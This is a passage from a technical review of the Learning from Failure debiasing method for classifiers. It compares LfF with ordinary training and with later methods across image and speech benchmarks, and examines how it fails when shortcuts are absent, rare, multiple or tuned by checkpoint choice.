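| Ordinary training | 55.64% | 60.96% | 69.00% | 82.88% |
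| LfF | 65.19% | 69.24% | 73.08% | 79.80% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 67.36% | 75.08% | 80.32% | 85.48% |

LfF starts almost 10 percentage points ahead and ends 3 points behind, a gap well beyond the variation between runs.

LfF probably loses its lead over ordinary training at 5% because of the biased network. The training set has 96 bias-conflicting images at 0.5% and 960 at 5%, so the training signal for age is much stronger at 5%. Once the biased network fits those images too, their weights are no longer much higher than those of the bias-aligned images. BiasEnsemble filters most bias-conflicting images out of the biased network's training set, and this puts LfF back ahead of ordinary training at 5%, which supports this explanation.

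Equal weights would only make LfF resemble ordinary training, though, so something else must make it perform worse than that. A plausible reason is that the remaining differences in weight reflect how easy each photograph is to classify, whether or not gender fits the label. Clear, typical faces then count for little, and the debiased network in effect learns from a smaller dataset.

The reversal doesn't happen on every dataset. With 5% bias-conflicting images, LfF still beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST (89.65% against 82.82%) and on Dogs & Cats (84.32% against 69.88%). The shortcut in both is colour, which is probably easier to learn than gender. On BAR, the two methods were within half a point of each other with either 1% or 5% bias-conflicting images.

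### When most examples have no shortcut

Every image in Colored MNIST has a colour that predicts some digit, so every image is either bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real data rarely look like this. They measure two properties of a dataset:

- The *magnitude* of one value of the shortcut, such as red, is the KL divergence between the labels in the whole dataset and the labels among examples with that value. For red in the 99% version of Colored MNIST, it is about 3.8.
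- The *prevalence* is the share of examples that have a value whose magnitude exceeds some threshold.

At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in the standard benchmarks. It is only 0.08 in COCO, a collection of web photos in which skateboards appear mostly with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset of predicted reoffending risk in which race is the shortcut.

Kuang and colleagues also prove that high prevalence requires matching frequencies. If a shortcut has two values and both strongly predict the label, each value must be about as common as the class it predicts. Suppose that half the photographs in a set show a man, and 5% show a skateboard, always with a man. A skateboard then predicts "man" perfectly, but 47% of the photographs without one also show a man, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps to predict the label. Kuang and colleagues call the photographs without a skateboard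 *bias-neutral*.

They then built versions of two benchmarks with weaker or rarer shortcuts. The last column adds their own change to LfF, described below.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| | Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| | Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
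| | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Strong and common | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| | Strong but rare | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |
| | Weak and rare | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

LfF helps only on the usual kind of benchmark. With no shortcut, it lowers accuracy by 24 points on Colored MNIST and 16 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With a strong but rare shortcut on Colored MNIST, it did worse even on the bias-conflicting images it is meant to help, with 58.0% accuracy compared with 85.2% for ordinary training.

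A NeurIPS reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper asked what LfF would do on an unbiased training set, and suspected that it would simply emphasise hard examples. The biased network still learns whatever is easiest, which, without a shortcut, is the ordinary look of each digit. GCE makes the network very confident about typical images, so those images get tiny weights.

The weight of a typical image falls further as the debiased network gets worse at classifying it. Suppose the biased network gives a typical 3 a probability of 0.999, and the debiased network's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The image's cross-entropy gradient for the debiased network more than doubles, but its weighted gradient falls by about half. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training with a strong but rare shortcut and found that LfF did neglect the bias-neutral images.

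Their remedy cuts the biased network's training images into patches and shuffles them. Shuffling destroys the shape of a digit but leaves its colour, so the biased network can't learn the target attribute. This improves on plain LfF in every row of the table. Where the shortcut is weak or rare, it brings LfF to within about 2 points of ordinary training. With no shortcut, it comes within a point on Colored MNIST but trails by almost 11 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it recovers only about a third of the loss. It beat ordinary training on one measure, accuracy on bias-conflicting images with the strong but rare shortcut on Colored MNIST, where it reached 90.6% compared with 85.2%. The remedy requires the user to know that the target attribute is a shape and that the shortcut is not.

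Kuang and colleagues base their claim that the weaker settings are realistic on a few datasets, and the tests in the table use artificial shortcuts. Still, a user who doesn't know whether a dataset has a shortcut risks a large drop in performance by applying LfF as a precaution.

### No exceptions, or several shortcuts

At the other extreme, the training set may contain no bias-conflicting examples. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2021) tested LfF and DisEnt on three such datasets and found that both scored about as badly as ordinary training, because there were no bias-conflicting examples to upweight. In *BiasEdit* (2026), Seo, Park and colleagues found the same on Colored MNIST, where LfF correctly classified 1.13% of bias-conflicting test images. On their three datasets with two classes, LfF scored between 30% and 40%, better than ordinary training but worse than guessing.

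Data with two shortcuts cause a different failure. In Multi-Color MNIST, the background of each digit has one colour on the left and another on the right, and both predict the digit. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, report accuracy for each combination:

| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the digit | Fits the digit | 100.0% | 99.6% |
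| Fits the digit | Conflicts | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| Conflicts | Fits the digit | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 58.2% | 52.0% |

The ordinary network relies mainly on the left colour. LfF removes this reliance completely, but its debiased network relies on the right colour instead. The biased network presumably learns the left colour, so it fails on images where that colour conflicts with the label. On most of those images the right colour still matches the label, so the debiased network can lower its weighted loss by learning the right colour without learning any shapes. Images on which both colours conflict with the label also get high weights, but there are too few of them to matter. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, similarly reports that reducing a model's use of one shortcut increases its dependence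 on others.

Seo and colleagues trained networks to recognise a smile in CelebA, with both gender and age as shortcuts. LfF raised worst-group accuracy from 46.90% to 51.08%, but accuracy on test data distributed like the training set fell from 96.62% to 62.15%. Adding BiasEnsemble lowered worst-group accuracy to 34.83% and accuracy on the training-like test data to 38.17%, which is worse than guessing.

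### The dispute over human knowledge

Nam and colleagues present LfF as a method that needs no expensive supervision on the bias. Another NeurIPS reviewer strongly disagreed with the paper's broader claim that the method works without knowledge of the shortcut. LfF assumes that the feature a network learns quickly is the unwanted one, but whether this is true depends on the task. For a colour classifier, the digit is the unwanted feature. To classify digits with LfF, the user therefore has to know that colour is unwanted and that networks learn it faster than shape. The paper criticised earlier methods for using this kind of domain knowledge.

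The reviewer accepted that the algorithm contains nothing specific to colour or gender, and counted this as an advantage. But the researchers had developed and evaluated it on pairs of attributes that people had chosen, such as digit and colour or action and place, so their design choices could favour those pairs.

According to the reviewer's comments after the rebuttal, Nam and colleagues said they would clarify what type of knowledge LfF and the earlier methods use. The reviewer was satisfied, but another reviewer lowered the paper's score partly because of the claims about supervision. The dispute is mostly about wording. LfF needs one correct judgement about the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't need anyone to label the shortcut in each image, which is usually the expensive part.

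Another reviewer pointed out that whether a shortcut is harmful may depend on the architecture, learning rate or number of training epochs.

If the judgement is wrong and the target attribute is the easier one, the biased network learns it. In the colour-naming task, the network would correctly classify both a red 3 and a red 7 as red, so its loss couldn't be used to identify the images that conflict with the digit shortcut. The harm might be small here, because the debiased network would also learn colour almost at once. It is probably greater when the target attribute is easy for the biased network but takes longer to learn fully. The closest test is the version of Colored MNIST without a shortcut, where the biased network could learn only the digits and LfF lost 24 points.

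### Choosing when to stop

Using LfF requires choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the network from some point in training. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on the unbiased test set, and building such a set normally requires shortcut labels.

To measure how much this matters, Seo and colleagues compared choosing checkpoints by accuracy on a held-out random fifth of the biased training set with choosing them by accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images. The table gives test accuracy over three runs when 1% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

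| Dataset | Method | Biased validation set: bias-conflicting | Biased validation set: bias-aligned | Best test result: bias-conflicting | Best test result: bias-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Ordinary training | 37.84% | 99.78% | 40.56% | 99.83% |
| | LfF | 50.44% | 94.67% | 71.04% | 82.27% |
| BFFHQ | Ordinary training | 54.54% | 99.16% | 58.76% | 98.80% |
| | LfF | 54.64% | 91.56% | 65.72% | 77.00% |
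| Dogs & Cats | Ordinary training | 27.28% | 96.75% | 37.90% | 93.39% |
| | LfF | 46.10% | 74.58% | 70.75% | 52.05% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 27.73% | 95.14% | 44.63% | 92.39% |
| | LfF | 58.60% | 75.64% | 70.65% | 47.95% |

On BFFHQ, LfF's lead on bias-conflicting images is 7 points when the checkpoint is chosen on the test set and 0.1 points when it is chosen on the biased validation set. Choosing on the test set favors LfF even when the same rule is used for every method, because on three of the four datasets LfF gains far more from picking the best checkpoint than ordinary training does.

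The rule for choosing a checkpoint can even reverse which method scores higher. On Dogs & Cats with 5% bias-conflicting images, LfF scored 82.10% on those images and ordinary training scored 59.85% when Seo and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test result. When they used the biased validation set to pick it, LfF scored 48.28% and ordinary training scored 56.55%. On BFFHQ at 5%, LfF scored lower than ordinary training under both rules, in line with the results of Lee and colleagues.

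Selecting checkpoints on the biased validation set is also unfair to LfF, because it favours checkpoints that rely on the shortcut. On BFFHQ at 1%, about 38 of the set's 3,840 images are bias-conflicting, so a network that uses only gender gets about 99% of the set right. This selection rule is still closer to what a user without shortcut labels can do. The main alternative is to fix the length of training in advance.

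Choosing q raises the same problem. With q close to 0, LfF tends to behave like ordinary training, which does very well on biased validation data, so tuning q on such data would tend to favour values near 0. Tuning it on an unbiased or group-labelled set uses information LfF is supposed to do without. Keeping q = 0.7, as Nam and colleagues did, avoids tuning, but this value may not suit other data.

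### Accuracy lost on bias-aligned examples

The same table shows that LfF, with either rule, does worse than ordinary training on the bias-aligned images of every dataset. In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer had already noted that the debiased network scored only about 60% on the bias-aligned images of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and asked whether the drop in accuracy was unavoidable.

Colour helps to classify a green 3, so a network that ignores colour loses some accuracy on such images. The average of the two accuracies is a fairer measure. With the biased validation set, LfF has a higher average than ordinary training on Colored MNIST (72.56% against 68.81%) and Waterbirds (67.12% against 61.44%), but a lower one on BFFHQ (73.10% against 76.85%) and Dogs & Cats (60.34% against 62.01%).

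However, LfF's best test checkpoint on Waterbirds scored 47.95% on bias-aligned images, and LfF with BiasEnsemble scored 29.00% on bias-aligned images in Dogs & Cats. Both tasks have two classes, so a loss of useful information can't explain accuracy below 50%. These networks appear to have learned to predict the opposite of the class the shortcut indicates.

With two classes, bias-conflicting examples have their own shortcut. If most cats in the training set are dark and most dogs are light, every bias-conflicting cat is light and every bias-conflicting dog is dark. Colour becomes useless to the debiased network only when the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples have equal total weight. If the bias-conflicting images have more than half of the weight, "light means cat" becomes a useful rule, even though it is wrong for every bias-aligned image.

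With ten classes, the bias-conflicting images can have up to 90% of the total weight before the correlation between colour and digit reverses, and even then a colour only makes one digit less likely. LfF can therefore overshoot much more easily on two-class photographs than on Colored MNIST.

LfF can also give bias-conflicting images too much weight more easily when there are more of them. If 1% of the images are bias-conflicting, each one needs 99 times the weight of a bias-aligned image for the group to reach half of the total, but at 5% it needs only 19 times. Results on two of the three photograph datasets fit this. As the bias-conflicting share rose from 1% to 5%, the bias-aligned accuracy of LfF's best test checkpoint fell from 52.05% to 32.82% on Dogs & Cats and from 47.95% to 31.40% on Waterbirds. On BFFHQ it rose from 77.00% to 82.68%, perhaps because the biased network learns the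 target attribute on that dataset and the weights never become as unequal.

A test set with only bias-conflicting images can't reveal this failure, because a reversed shortcut gives the right answer on all of them. Lee and colleagues used such test sets for BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR.

### Comparisons since 2025

Most tests of LfF use images, but Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) adapted it to speech in *EMO-Debias*, as one of 13 methods for reducing gender bias in emotion recognition. For each emotion in the training data, they made one gender 20 times as common as the other, with men in the majority for anger, for example, and women for sadness. A clip can express several emotions, so they weighted the GCE loss by how strongly listeners heard each one.

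Their main measure of bias is the gap in true-positive rate, which is the difference between men and women in how often the system detects an emotion that is present. The table gives this gap and the F1 score, a measure of performance that balances missed emotions against false alarms. WavLM and XLSR are pretrained speech models that turn sound into features. Reweighting uses gender labels to give the rarer gender more weight.

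| Dataset and speech model | Measure | Ordinary training | LfF | Reweighting by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, WavLM | Gap | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| | F1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MSP-Podcast, XLSR | Gap | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | F1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| CREMA-D, WavLM | Gap | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| | F1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CREMA-D, XLSR | Gap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| | F1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

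Lin and colleagues compared LfF with ordinary training on four fairness measures, using two datasets and two speech models. LfF improved nine of the 16 results and tied on the other seven at two decimal places, but only the gains with XLSR on MSP-Podcast were more than marginal. They describe LfF as one of the two most robust methods they tested, because it beat ordinary training on all four measures with little loss of performance, but the published figures support a weaker conclusion. LfF did no serious harm here. With gender labels, simple reweighting could reduce the gap much further, but with some loss of F1 on MSP-Podcast.

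De Moura Matos and colleagues compared LfF with BISE, which starts from an ordinary trained network and removes the parts that contribute most to its use of the shortcut. BISE can then train the remaining subnetwork further. In BiasedMNIST, the shortcut is the colour of the background.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned share | Ordinary training | LfF | BISE with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
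| | 99.5% | 75.1% | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| | 99.7% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.18% | 50.27% | 57.22% |
| | 99% | 26.89% | 33.07% | 42.44% |
| | 99.5% | 22.03% | 28.57% | 34.18% |

LfF beats ordinary training in every row but one. At 99.7% on BiasedMNIST, only about 180 of the 60,000 images are bias-conflicting, which may be too few for the debiased network to learn from. Kuang and colleagues likewise found that LfF's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose as the shortcut became stronger, then fell when it became extreme.

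BISE leads in this table, but it uses shortcut labels and LfF doesn't, so the comparison isn't like for like. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried BISE without true labels on CelebA, guessing the shortcut from the predictions of a network trained for one epoch. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with ordinary training to 87.5%, but they averaged this result over the three best runs, so it is higher than a typical run would give.

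BiasEdit creates the missing examples instead of weighting existing ones. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method picks the keyword that carries the most information about the class, considering only keywords that make the class more likely and excluding the class name. On BFFHQ, it picked "woman" for the young class and "man" for the old one. An image editor then changes either the shortcut or the target attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. An ordinary network trains on the original and edited images together.

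With 1% bias-conflicting images and the biased validation set, Seo and colleagues report these averages of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 68.81% | 72.56% | 94.58% |
| BFFHQ | 76.85% | 73.10% | 84.10% |
| Dogs & Cats | 62.01% | 60.34% | 80.06% |

BiasEdit also keeps almost all of the bias-aligned accuracy, at 98.80% on BFFHQ, and it works when the training set has no exceptions. Its advantage comes partly from large pretrained models that did not exist in 2020, and it can only fix a shortcut that a keyword can describe and an editor can change. It also treats the most informative keyword as unwanted, an assumption much like the one the reviewer objected to in LfF. If that keyword described a legitimate feature of the class, BiasEdit would train the classifier to ignore it.
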